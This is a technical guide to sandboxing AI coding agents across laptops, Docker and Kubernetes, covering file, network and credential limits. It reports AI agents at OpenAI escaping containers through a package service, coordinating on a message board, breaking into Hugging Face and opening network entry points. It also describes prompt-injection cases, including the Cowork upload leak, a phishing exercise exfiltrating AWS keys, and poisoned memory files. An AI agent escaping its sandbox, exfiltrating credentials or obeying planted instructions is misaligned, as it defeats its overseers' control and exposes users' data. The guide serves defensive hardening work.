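| Claude Code or Codex sandbox, default rules | Readable | Readable | Immediately |
| Codex, reading limited to the workspace | Blocked | Readable unless she denies it | Immediately |
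| Docker, direct mount | Absent | Readable | Immediately |
| Docker, clone mode | Absent | **Readable** | When she fetches them |
| Docker, no mount | Absent | Absent | When she fetches the branch |
| The hosted service's pod | Absent | Absent | When she fetches the branch |

In clone mode, the agent can still read ignored files such as `.env`. Docker leaves them out when it copies the repository into the virtual machine, but it makes the copy from a read-only mount of the whole folder, which the agent can also read. Docker warns that clone mode protects the repository from modification but not from inspection. In the last two rows, the code comes from the Git host, which never had the `.env` file.

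### Open reading with a closed network

The argument for open reading is that a private file does no harm until its contents leave the sandbox. If commands can't contact any server, an agent that reads Ines's SSH key has nowhere to send it. Tight read rules also make tools fail, and each failure gives Ines a reason to approve a run outside the sandbox, where no limit applies. NVIDIA's ranking is consistent with this view, since it lists network limits as required and read limits as only recommended.

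The network is never completely closed, because the agent program sends the output of each command to the model provider. Cohen and Fogel therefore count anything a command prints as open to theft. That is a little too strict for Ines, who already sends the provider her source code and presumably doesn't regard it as an attacker. But once a key is in the conversation, the agent can copy it into anything it writes. If it puts the key in a test file and pushes the branch, everyone who can read the repository has the key. Cohen and Fogel also list a case from November 2025 in which Cursor, another coding agent, exposed credentials because it could read the full disk.

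A command can copy a private file into the workspace while the network is off, and another command can send the copy out the next day, after Ines has approved a new domain. To keep the file private, the network limit would have to hold for as long as the copy exists. In Claude Code, the limit would also have to cover the agent's own tool for fetching web pages, which the list of allowed domains doesn't restrict.

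Open read access therefore seems acceptable when the job stays on the laptop without network access and a person reads the result before it goes anywhere. Ines's bug fix ends with a push, so she should limit read access to the workspace and whatever else her tools need. For files such as shell settings, NVIDIA suggests the useful compromise of allowing reads while the sandbox starts and blocking them afterwards.

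### What the agent can change

Anthropic's Cowork has three mount modes. A read-only folder suits reference material, such as the tax rules Ines's program must follow. A read-write folder lets the agent create, change and delete files. The third mode allows reading and writing but not deletion, which suits a folder of finished invoices that the agent should add to.

Even when deletion is banned, a program that can change a file can usually replace everything in it, so Ines would still need a backup. The mode probably suits documents better than code, because Git often deletes an old file to replace it with a new version.

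The size of the writable area matters as much as the mode. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff makes a whole `~/development` folder writable, so jobs involving several repositories need fewer approvals. If Ines copied it and kept her projects there, a mistake in the invoicing job could damage all of them. Giving the agent its own branch wouldn't prevent this. Docker's *Workspace trust* calls a separate branch "a workflow convenience, not a security boundary", because the agent still has the full repository mounted.

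Some folders outside the workspace are much more dangerous to open to an agent than others. NVIDIA gives the example of `~/.local/bin`, where an attacker could leave a malicious copy of `python` that Ines would later run herself. A changed `~/.gitconfig` could redirect her code to another server. If an installer needs one extra folder, she should first check whether other programs run anything from it, then open only that folder.

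Letting an agent write to files can also let other programs write to them. OpenAI considered using Windows integrity levels, which stop less trusted processes from changing more trusted files. Codex would have run at low integrity, so the workspace would have needed a low-integrity label too. Wiesen rejected the idea because every other low-integrity process on the machine could then have written to the developer's code. Codex instead attaches its own identity to each command, and Windows allows a write only if both the user account and that identity have permission.

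#### Links that lead out of the folder

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. Suppose the sandbox permits writing anywhere in `invoicing`, and the repository contains a link called `invoicing/notes` that points to Ines's shell settings. A program that checks only the text of the path will allow a write to `invoicing/notes`, because the path begins with `invoicing`. The operating system then follows the link and changes the shell settings.

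A program that checks file paths has to follow any symbolic link first and check the path it leads to, as Anthropic advises for anyone building file mounts. It also has to make sure that nobody swaps the link between the check and the write. Rules that the kernel enforces are less prone to these mistakes, because the kernel checks the file it is about to open. The risk is greatest in ordinary programs that approve paths on the agent's behalf, such as the agent's file tools or the host program behind a shared folder.

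Existing products handle links differently. Docker Sandboxes doesn't follow symbolic links that point outside the workspace. On a Mac, if one of Claude Code's protected paths passes through a link, the sandbox also protects the real location. Similarly, in repositories where `.git` is a file that gives the location of the real Git folder, Codex makes both read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

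Hard links are harder to guard against because a hard link is a second name for the same file, rather than a pointer to it. Docker acknowledges that if a file in a directly mounted workspace is also hard-linked to a location elsewhere, the agent can read and change that file through the workspace. This can happen without an attacker, because some package managers save disk space by hard-linking each project's libraries to one shared copy. If Ines's package manager does this, an agent that edits the date library to test a theory could change it for every project on her laptop that uses that version. Clone mode prevents this because it mounts her repository as read-only.

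### Files that run after the agent has stopped

A Git hook is a script that Git runs at a set moment, such as just before a commit. Suppose a planted instruction leads the agent to write a hook in the invoicing repository. A rule that allows writes anywhere in the workspace permits this. The agent finishes and the sandbox closes, with every limit having worked as configured. An hour later Ines commits her own work, and Git runs the attacker's hook outside the sandbox, under her account and with access to everything she can reach.

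Git is the outside component here, a trusted program that acts on what the agent wrote. Editors, build tools and other agents can do the same. The table shows which of these files a command can change under each product's default rules, with Claude Code's sandbox turned on.

| File in the workspace | What runs it later | Claude Code sandbox | Codex | Docker direct mount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git hooks | Git, on a commit or push | Blocked | Blocked | **Writable** |
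| Editor tasks in `.vscode` | The editor, sometimes as soon as the folder opens | Blocked | **Writable** | **Writable** |
| The agent's own settings | The agent program, often at startup | Blocked | Blocked | **Writable** |
| Build files such as `Makefile` | The build tool | **Writable** | **Writable** | **Writable** |
| Instructions for the build server | The build server, after a push | **Writable** | **Writable** | **Writable** |

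For file access, Docker's separate kernel protects Ines less than access rules on a shared kernel do. The virtual machine keeps the agent's processes off her laptop, but with a direct mount, any file the agent writes appears there immediately. Clone mode fixes most of this because Ines decides what to merge.

Claude Code's list of protected paths is unusually thorough and includes files that would make Git treat the workspace as a special kind of repository with its own settings and hooks. On Linux, if a protected settings file doesn't exist yet, the sandbox puts an empty read-only file there while a command runs, so the command can't create one. OpenAI describes protection for `.codex` and `.agents` only where those folders already exist.

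Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so the agent can't commit its fix without permission to leave the sandbox. Claude Code lets the agent write to most of the folder, except the hooks and the configuration file. Claude Code's rule is more practical for Ines's job because the agent can make an ordinary commit without an exception.

There is also a gap for people who use both agents, because neither Claude Code's list nor Codex's includes the other agent's settings folder. Docker points out that both folders can define commands that run automatically, so either agent might change what the other does at its next start. Ines can close the gap by adding one rule in each product. NVIDIA would go further and block agents from changing any such file, even with the user's approval.

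A list can't protect the build files, because the agent's job often includes changing them. Ines's agent may have to edit the file that names the date library's version, and the same file can hold scripts that run during installation. Somebody has to read those changes, and Docker advises treating them like a pull request (a proposed code change) from an untrusted contributor. Ines would have to check the hooks separately, because `git diff`, the usual command for reviewing changes, doesn't show them.

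Programs in a local Docker sandbox can put text on the laptop's clipboard, so after running untrusted code, Ines should check the clipboard before she pastes from it into a terminal.

#### Settings that ran before the user agreed

An agent program can itself be the outside component. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer cloned a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository contained a settings file that defined a Claude Code hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the hook before prompting the developer to confirm that they trusted the folder.

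In the other two flaws, Claude Code also processed input from the folder before the user had accepted it. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings. Anthropic now advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project or loading its settings as cautiously as a request from the internet.

The fix helps Ines when she opens a stranger's repository. It helps less with a folder she accepted months ago, because an agent may have changed the settings since then, so she depends on the protected paths there.

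### The same questions in a pod

A pod starts with the files in its image and any volumes the operator attaches. The worst volume to give an agent is a host path, which gives the pod a folder from the node's disk. Even a read-only host path could expose other customers' code if it covers the folder where the node keeps their pods' data. A writable one could let the agent change a script that the node later runs. The Baseline standard forbids host paths, and an agent that fixes bugs doesn't need one.

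A read-only root file system stops the agent from changing the container's own programs, including Git and the compiler. The operator attaches one writable volume for the workspace and another for temporary files. The new date library also has to go on a writable volume, so the agent can still change it.

The persistent volume access mode "ReadOnlyMany" is easy to misread, because it doesn't block writes after the volume is mounted. Kubernetes uses the mode to match volumes with requests. To prevent writes, the operator has to mark the volume as read-only in the pod's specification.

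Only the branch has to be kept after the pod is destroyed. When the agent pushes it, the company's build server may run the tests automatically, and many build servers take their instructions from a file in the same branch. The agent's code then runs on a machine that may hold the keys for publishing the invoicing program. Destroying the pod doesn't prevent this, because the code has already left it.

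Anthropic's hosted coding service sends pushes through a proxy that checks, among other things, that they go only to the session's assigned branch. This protects the other branches, but the proxy can't determine whether new tests in the pushed code are safe to run. The build server should therefore treat an agent's branch like a stranger's, give it no access to publishing keys, and ignore changes to the build instructions until a person has approved them. The same applies to Docker's sandboxes without a mount, which also send out their work as branches, according to Docker's *Workflow patterns*.

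### Planted instructions that return

When an agent starts a new session, it reloads its memory files, including any instructions planted in them. Claude Code, for example, keeps standing notes in `CLAUDE.md`. If a malicious bug report causes Ines's agent to add a line there, the line remains after the bug report is gone. Anthropic sees the same danger in the saved state of agents that run on a schedule.

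NVIDIA includes `CLAUDE.md` among the files an agent shouldn't be able to change, but the copy in the project folder isn't on the list of paths that Claude Code's sandbox protects. That is understandable, since developers often want the agent to record what it has learned about a project. A sensible compromise is to make the file read-only for any job that reads text from the public, and to let the agent update it in other jobs, where Ines reviews the change. Anthropic expects agents will also need classifiers that check for planted instructions at the start of each session.

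Long-lived sandboxes make the problem worse. Docker keeps installed packages and the agent's state and history until the user removes the sandbox, so anything planted there could remain for months. NVIDIA recommends destroying and rebuilding long-running sandboxes on a schedule, perhaps weekly for virtual machines.

Rebuilding doesn't help if the planted line is in the repository. If Ines merges a branch that contains it, the line reaches every colleague who pulls the code, and their agents will read it even on laptops where nobody opened the bug report. Changes to an agent's notes therefore need the same review as changes to the program.

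## Which machines an agent can reach over the network

Most sandboxes control an agent's outgoing traffic, or egress, with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the agent's behalf. The proxy connects only to destinations on an allowlist. In failures at Anthropic and OpenAI, data or agents got out through a destination the operator had permitted, so the hard part is deciding which destinations to allow.

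### One download on the laptop

Suppose Ines's agent runs the package installer on her laptop with Claude Code's sandbox turned on. Anthropic's documentation describes roughly this sequence:

1. Claude Code starts a proxy on the laptop, outside the sandbox.
2. On Linux, bubblewrap starts the installer in a network namespace with no connection to any network. A relay carries the installer's traffic to the proxy through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. On a Mac, the installer stays on the ordinary network, but Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy's local port.
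3. Environment variables tell the installer where the proxy is. The installer asks the proxy to connect it to the registry, which it identifies by name.
4. The proxy looks for that name on the allowlist. If the name isn't there, the command waits while Ines decides, or a classifier decides for her in automatic mode.
5. The proxy looks up the registry's address. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to the laptop itself or to a few other local addresses, such as a cloud machine's metadata server.
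6. The proxy opens the connection and passes encrypted data in both directions without reading it.

A hostile program can ignore the environment variables, but then it has no route to the network. Some legitimate programs ignore them too, so plain `ssh` and most database drivers can't connect even to a permitted server. UDP traffic can't get out either.

These failures are safe, but the workarounds may not be. If Ines's tests need a database already running on her laptop, Anthropic suggests that on Linux she run the test command outside the sandbox, without file or network limits. On a Mac, she can change a setting to let commands connect to every local port. The agent could then use a local service that requires no password, such as a debugger, to act outside the sandbox. On Linux, it would be safer for the tests to start their own database, since a command can reach servers it started.

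Permissions also differ in how long they last. If Ines answers "Yes" when the installer requests access to the registry, every later command in the session can reach it too, including the tests. In automatic mode, the agent instead lists the hosts each command needs, and an approved list applies only to that command. This suits a job whose install step needs the network and whose test step doesn't. The mode that bypasses permissions allows every host unless Ines or her employer has made the allowlist strict, so an agent shouldn't run unattended in that mode without the strict setting.

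Codex starts with the network off. According to OpenAI, turning on the network without Codex's proxy gives commands unrestricted network access, and turning on only the proxy has no effect. Docker Sandboxes sends permitted TCP connections through a proxy on the laptop and blocks UDP unless the user enables an experimental feature.

An allowlist can also fail when it is empty. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records a bug in the open-source package Anthropic uses for Claude Code's sandbox. If the policy listed no permitted domains, the package didn't properly enforce the network limit, and sandboxed code could make outside requests. A user who wanted to block all network access would have had the least protection, and would have found out only by trying a connection that should have failed. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

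The network limit also depends on the file limit, because a command that can change Ines's shell settings can add code that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

### What each kind of filter can see

Network filters differ mainly in how much of a connection they can examine.

| Filter | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Address and port | The numeric address, port and protocol | Which of several sites at that address the agent is using, and what it sends |
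| Host name | The server name that the program supplies | What the program sends, and whether the encrypted connection really goes to the named site |
| Request content | The method, path, headers and body of each request | Whether an ordinary-looking request contains private data |

Address filters are fast and work for any program, but they are poorly suited to controlling access to websites. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same addresses and change those addresses without notice. A rule that permits the package registry might therefore also permit an unrelated site, or might block the registry after its address changes.

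Filtering by name solves both problems as long as the program gives the real name of the server it connects to. Claude Code's proxy relies on the name the program supplies and by default doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that hostile code may therefore be able to reach servers that aren't on the list. The form of a name also matters. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com`, while an entry without the asterisk covers only the host it names.

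To filter requests by content, the proxy has to decrypt each one and encrypt it again for the real server. This works only if programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate, and some reject it. The proxy can also read every password and key in the traffic, which makes it a more valuable target. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic, but only so that the proxy can insert credentials. Users who want content rules have to supply their own proxy, and Claude Code's allowlist, prompts and local-address check don't apply to traffic that goes through it.

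A modest content rule is to permit only requests that fetch data. In 2025 Willison described such an option in OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, which limited agents to HTTP's GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods. Codex's default allowlist of common dependencies had 71 domains, and limiting the methods makes a list that long less dangerous because it blocks ordinary uploads. But the agent writes the address in a GET request and can put a short secret in it.

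### The smallest policy for the pod

Claude Code and Codex start with little or no network access, while an ordinary Kubernetes pod can contact every other pod and usually the internet. To restrict a pod's access, an operator creates a NetworkPolicy, an object that lists the connections certain pods may make or accept. Once a policy on outgoing traffic selects a pod, the pod can make only the connections that some policy permits. Operators who use Agent Sandbox still need to take this step. Kubernetes' *Composing Sandbox with Network Policies* shows how to combine a sandbox with a policy, but the combined object in its example creates the policy only if the operator enables it.

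Kubernetes stores a NetworkPolicy but relies on the network plugin, the software that connects the cluster's pods, to enforce it. Some plugins don't enforce policies. On a cluster that uses one, Kubernetes accepts the policy without an error, but the policy has no effect on the pod's traffic.

A standard policy identifies destinations by pod, by section of the cluster or by range of addresses, and it can limit the ports. It can't name a package registry or look inside a request. An operator who needs rules about names can install a plugin that adds them, such as Cilium, or restrict the pod to a proxy that checks names itself. With a proxy, the policy for Ines's bug fix can be short:

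```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: proxy-only
  namespace: customer-ines
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: egress
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: egress-proxy
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 3128
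```

The empty `podSelector` near the top applies the policy to every pod in Ines's namespace. The policy lists `Ingress` but gives no rules for it, so other pods can't connect to hers. The only outgoing rule permits one port on the proxy. Its two selectors form a single list item, so a destination must match both. A dash before the second `podSelector` would make the selectors alternatives, and Ines's agent could then contact that port on every pod in the proxy's namespace.

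The policy doesn't allow lookups through DNS, the system that turns names into addresses, because a lookup can carry data to an outside server. The hosted service therefore has to give the pod the proxy's numeric address, and the proxy looks up all other names. The pod can connect to only one port, much like a sandboxed command on a Mac.

The policy can fail to block a connection in three cases. Policies add together, so if a colleague creates a broader one for the same pods, Ines's agent can make any connection that either policy allows. A standard policy can't block traffic between a pod and its own node. Most plugins don't apply policies to a pod that joins the node's network, which is one reason the Baseline standard forbids that setting.

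### A cluster that starts closed

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, runs agents on Kubernetes with a system called Hawk. A Hawk sandbox with no network settings can reach only the cluster's DNS and the other pods in the same test run, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*.

Hawk also controls who can give a test network access. At its standard level, the test's author can grant it in the test's own files. At the strict level, only the person who launches the tests can grant it, and Hawk refuses to run a test configured for internet access if that person has named no destinations. A hosted coding service must similarly decide whether a settings file in a customer's repository can add domains to the allowlist. If it can, anyone who gets a change merged can add a domain.

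Some of Hawk's limits apply at both levels. A cluster-wide Cilium policy blocks the operator's main private network and the metadata server. It selects pods by a label on their namespace, so it still covers a pod whose own label is wrong. If no other rule permits a connection, the pod loses all outside access, which is the safer way to fail. However, all outgoing traffic shares one public address, so an outside server that trusts that address trusts every sandbox in the deployment.

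Hawk's agent program, which METR calls the runner, queries the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no route to the model provider. In Ines's pod the agent program runs beside the commands it starts, so the model provider has to be on the allowlist. Hawk's arrangement would remove the provider from her four likely destinations, but the runner itself needs open network access and processes whatever text the agent's tools return.

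At the strict level, a proxy outside the sandbox usually checks the content of requests. For each host on the list, it permits only methods that fetch data, with a request body of at most one byte. On GitHub and two similar sites, it also permits what `git clone` sends, so an agent can copy a repository but can't push to one. Anything else needs a rule that names the host and can restrict the methods and paths. Ines's agent would need such a rule to push. The rule could limit the push to her repository but not to one branch, because Git puts the branch name in the request body. Anthropic's hosted coding service avoids this limitation with a proxy that parses Git's messages.

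Checking content causes compatibility problems. METR's proxy doesn't support WebSockets, HTTP/2 or gRPC, which many modern services use. Java clients tend to ignore the proxy settings, and browsers reject the proxy's certificate. If an operator permits the whole internet to avoid these problems, a sandbox under gVisor bypasses the proxy, so the operator loses its request log and its limits on request methods as well as the allowlist.

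METR says that even when everything works, limiting HTTP methods doesn't control what an agent writes in a path, query or header, or what a server does when it receives a GET request. METR also warns that where Hawk permits a range of addresses, an agent can reach anything a server in that range relays.

### Destinations or capabilities

METR's warnings are relevant to a disagreement about what an allowlist is. In October 2025, Anthropic presented Claude Code's network limit as a filter on destinations. Anthropic argued that if the agent can connect only to approved servers, a planted instruction can't make it leak sensitive information or contact an attacker's server. This view is simple enough for a developer to apply when a prompt appears, and the filter stops the most direct kind of leak, such as the one in Anthropic's phishing exercise. But the argument depends on attackers being unable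 to use the approved servers.

The Claude Cowork leak described earlier showed that this assumption could fail even for Anthropic's own servers. The malicious file contained instructions and an API key for the attacker's account, and Claude used that key to upload the user's files. The proxy allowed the connection because it checked only the destination, `api.anthropic.com`.

Anthropic concluded that adding a domain to an allowlist is better understood as granting the agent every function it can reach there. In Cowork, permission to call the model had also let the agent upload files to anyone's Anthropic account.

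Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to the API. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests made with an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. A prompt-injected agent can still upload files, but only to the user's own account, where the attacker can't read them.

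Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, so Anthropic put this proxy in the virtual machine instead of checking requests on the servers. The proxy therefore depends on the guest kernel, as OpenShell's did in Red Hat's combined pod. A proxy on the host could probably make the same check more safely, though Anthropic doesn't discuss that option.

For Ines's bug fix, the two views lead to quite different rules:

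| Destination | What the job needs | What a rule on the host name also permits |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Calls to the model with the session's own token | Uploads to other people's accounts |
| Package registry | Downloads | Publishing a package that contains her code |
| Git host | Fetching one repository and pushing one branch | Pushing to an attacker's repository |
| Documentation site | Reading pages | Sending text in a search or a web address |

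Several of the extra actions need a key, but the Cowork case shows that an attacker can supply one along with the instructions. Anthropic's later view is therefore right for any public service where strangers can open accounts. Treating an entry as a plain destination is reasonable for a server that accepts no uploads and is closed to outsiders, such as a company's own read-only documentation.

Wildcards make the problem worse because they let an agent use functions on servers that the user has never heard of. Docker acknowledges that its default list includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides AI, and advises users to remove entries they don't need.

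### A permitted package service at OpenAI

An allowlist entry can also give an agent access to functions that the server was never meant to offer. OpenAI's agents reached the internet this way before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in containers whose network rules varied with the task. The containers got software from an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, rather than directly from public package registries. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch the software, and many containers shared the same login for it.

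| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a request for other agents in the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the activity, and they advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it with tighter access |
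| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect the activity with Hugging Face and begin containment |

The technical report dates the first internet access through the package service to about six weeks before the July escape. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), which draws on an earlier presentation by OpenAI, reports that the agent escaped within an hour. That may be true of a single test run, but an operator who relied on it would miss how much time OpenAI had to notice.

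The direct limits on outgoing traffic were partly effective. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls, which didn't depend on that machine, blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package service, which those controls allowed it to reach.

OpenAI traces the agents' persistence partly to tasks they couldn't do. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. In an earlier training run, an agent had looked for a way out because its task depended on linked files that the sandbox blocked. Blocking network access to something a job needs can therefore give an agent a reason to test the boundary. If Ines's job depends on a private library that the pod can't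 reach, the service should supply the library or have the agent stop and report the problem.

The incident probably overstates the risk from an ordinary coding agent. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure the models' hacking ability, the tasks called for breaking into software, and the model mainly responsible was a research model trained to be persistent. In preliminary tests, running the same kind of evaluation with Codex's normal program and instructions cut attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of their former rate. That is reassuring for Ines on her laptop, but less so for the hosted service, where a customer can supply his own instructions and may be trying to escape the sandbox from the start.

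GitLab draws a broader lesson than Anthropic did from Cowork. An allowlist lets an agent use the functions of each permitted server, and if the agent can take over one of those servers, it can also reach whatever that server can reach. GitLab points out that this applies to build servers, hosted sandboxes and networked tool servers.

### Limiting the proxy's own reach

A package service that can contact only the registries it copies from is much less useful to an intruder than one that can reach the whole internet. GitLab recommends this limit, which would have made the package service a poor route to Hugging Face. The limit has to be enforced outside the service, because an agent that takes over the service can change its settings. Ines's hosted service therefore needs a second network rule for the proxy's pods. A standard NetworkPolicy can't identify the registries by domain name, so the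 operator needs name-based rules from the plugin or a separate firewall.

It would also help to split the work between two programs. Anyone who controls a single proxy for packages, the model and Git can reach all three. A separate package service needs to reach only the registries. In the strictest version, the package service has no outgoing connections, and a scheduled job outside the agents' reach copies approved packages into it. Ines might then have to wait a day for the newest date library, which seems reasonable for a service that runs strangers' code.

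GitLab also recommends removing functions that agents don't need. A package installer only downloads files, so the operator can block the service's administrative pages and anything else an installer never uses. GitLab advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the public internet, which means patching it quickly and not giving every pod the same login.

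An agent also shouldn't be able to change its own network limits. On 19 July, in a separate episode, OpenAI's agents gained control of a research cluster and created public entry points that might have exposed internal systems to internet traffic. OpenAI says its new firewalls and gateways will stop workloads, and any services those workloads have compromised, from changing the network's limits. On the hosted service, the account that Ines's pod runs under should not be allowed to create or edit NetworkPolicies.

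OpenAI now also requires two separate layers of network isolation for risky code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It bans such code from reaching the internet directly or through another service, except through a cache of web content for specific jobs. This rule was missing in July. An operator can apply it by checking where each server on the allowlist can connect.

A package service is easier to monitor than most systems because its normal traffic is predictable. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large amounts of outgoing data, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any use of administrative functions. Alerts help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but let the evaluation continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, a team should pause the activity if it can't show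 within 30 minutes that a serious alert about an agent's behaviour is false.

Tool servers on Ines's laptop can serve the same role as the package service did at OpenAI. Docker runs local tool servers outside the virtual machine with the laptop's permissions, and the agent reaches them through a gateway. If one of them can fetch any web page, the agent can use it to do so even when the proxy's allowlist is empty. Ines should judge each tool server as she would an allowlist entry, by everything it can do and everywhere it can connect.

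## Which credentials an agent can use

An allowlist limits which servers an agent can contact, and credentials determine what those servers let it do. A credential is a password, key or token that a server accepts as proof of who is asking. Ines's agent needs one to call the model and another to push a branch. Her laptop holds many more, and a pod can receive some that nobody meant to give it.

### Credentials on the laptop

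| Location | How a process gets the credential | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Key files | Opens the file | A rule that denies reading, or a virtual machine without the folder |
| Environment variables | Inherits them when it starts | Starting the agent with a cleaned environment |
| Keychain | Asks the operating system, or runs a program that has access | A virtual machine, or a rule that blocks the keychain service |
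| SSH signing socket | Connects to the socket and requests a signature | Blocking the socket, or unloading the keys |
| Browser sessions | Reads saved cookies, or controls a logged-in browser | Denying reads of the browser's profile, and giving the agent a browser with no logins |

Credentials stored in files are the easiest to steal. Anthropic lists more than a dozen kinds of these files, including `~/.aws/credentials` for Amazon's cloud and `~/.git-credentials`, which holds Git passwords as plain text. Some of them, such as `.env` and npm's `.npmrc`, often sit in the workspace, where a rule about the home folder doesn't cover them.

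File rules don't protect environment variables, because a process has them from the moment it starts. If Ines's shell settings load a cloud key, every program she starts from the terminal inherits it, including the agent and each command the agent runs. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, written for a framework whose agents handle unpublished security reports, describes a wrapper that starts Claude Code without the variables that look like credentials.

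The SSH signing socket belongs to a helper program that keeps private keys in memory and signs login requests. A process that connects to it can get signatures but can't copy the keys. Running the agent in a virtual machine doesn't necessarily remove this access. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that Docker Sandboxes forwards the socket, if the laptop has one, into the microVM. Ines's agent could then log in to any server that her network policy permits and that accepts one of her loaded keys, so she should load only the key the job needs.

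#### The phishing exercise

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude sent out credentials from an ordinary key file, `~/.aws/credentials`, in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same well-written prompt, which a researcher had emailed to an employee, so the figure isn't a success rate for phishing in general.

The defences in and around the model check for actions that depart from what the user wants. They had little to detect here because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script. An approval prompt would have gone to the employee who had already trusted the email.

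The remaining defenses were file and network limits, which work regardless of intent, but Claude Code's sandbox doesn't fully provide either by default. Commands can read the credentials file in `~/.aws`, and a connection to an unfamiliar domain may only prompt the same phished employee for approval. To stop this attack reliably, an employer would have to block reads of `~/.aws` or enforce a strict domain allowlist, in settings that employees can't override.

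The prompt remained a hazard after the exercise. When staff shared it on Slack, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Credentials in a pod

| Location | How a process gets the credential | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Service account token | Reads a file that Kubernetes adds to containers by default | `automountServiceAccountToken: false`, and no volume that adds a token |
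| Mounted Secret | Reads a file in the volume | Leaving the Secret out of the pod's specification |
| Environment variables | Inherits them when it starts | Leaving them out of the specification and the image |
| Cloud metadata server | Sends a web request to a fixed address | A network policy or a setting from the cloud provider |

A service account is an identity that Kubernetes gives to a pod. Any process in the pod, including the agent, can use the account's token to make requests to the cluster's control plane, within the rights the operator has granted. The default account usually has few rights, but if an operator has let it read Secrets, the Kubernetes objects that store passwords and keys, the agent can read them too. The token may also work outside the cluster. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* warns that if the account is linked to an AWS role, anyone with the token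 can exchange it for AWS credentials.

Fixing an invoicing bug doesn't require access to the control plane, so Ines's pod shouldn't have the token. Turning off automatic mounting isn't enough, because a pod's specification can still add a token through a projected volume, which combines several sources in one folder. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, an example set of rules for Agent Sandbox, rejects sandboxes that mount a token automatically or through a projected volume.

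#### Host networking and the metadata server

A cloud provider's metadata server gives a virtual machine information about itself and can issue credentials for the machine's identity. Kubernetes nodes need some of that identity's permissions for their work, such as attaching network interfaces on AWS. If a pod can reach the same server, it may obtain the node's credentials. Microsoft's *Secure AKS network access* warns that the pod then has the same permissions in Azure as the node.

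Kubernetes claims that setting `hostNetwork: false` effectively blocks the metadata server. The setting gives a pod its own network namespace, but it doesn't filter what leaves that namespace. It is also the default for ordinary pods, so if the claim were right, hardly any pod would have the problem. The cloud providers' own documentation contradicts it:

| Where the pod runs | Can it reach the node's metadata with `hostNetwork: false`? | What blocks it |
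|---|---|---|
| Azure's Kubernetes service | **Yes, by default** | A network policy, or an optional restriction still in preview |
| Amazon's Kubernetes service | **Yes, unless the operator prevents it** | A network policy, or version 2 of the metadata service with a hop limit of 1 |
| Google's service, without workload identity | **Yes** | Turning on workload identity |
| Google's service, in gVisor | No | Google's gVisor setup |
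| Google's service, in a microVM | **Yes, unless a policy prevents it** | A network policy |

Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* states that all pods in a cluster can reach the endpoint by default. An optional restriction blocks pods with `hostNetwork: false`, but it is in preview and Microsoft doesn't intend it for production. It also conflicts with several common add-ons, including Azure Policy, so many operators will find a network policy more practical.

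On Amazon EKS, host networking matters only in combination with a limit on how many network hops a reply from the metadata service can make. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* describes this limit. When it is set to 1, the reply reaches the node but can't continue into a pod's separate network. A pod on the node's own network doesn't need the extra hop, so it can still get the credentials. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* adds that requiring version 2 of the metadata service isn't enough if the limit is higher.

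The claim might have arisen from how Google's service works. The Kubernetes policy also requires gVisor on Google's nodes, and Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* confirms that gVisor pods there can't reach the node's metadata. On Google's service, a sandbox that follows the whole policy is therefore protected by gVisor, not by the setting that Kubernetes credits. An operator who copies that setting to Azure, or replaces gVisor with a microVM, could lose the protection without noticing.

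The proxy-only network policy for Ines's pod should block the metadata server on any of these services if the network plugin enforces the policy, because it allows traffic only to the proxy. The proxy must also refuse requests to metadata server addresses. METR's Hawk system also blocks the address Amazon uses to give pods credentials for their own AWS roles, which a rule written only for the metadata server would miss.

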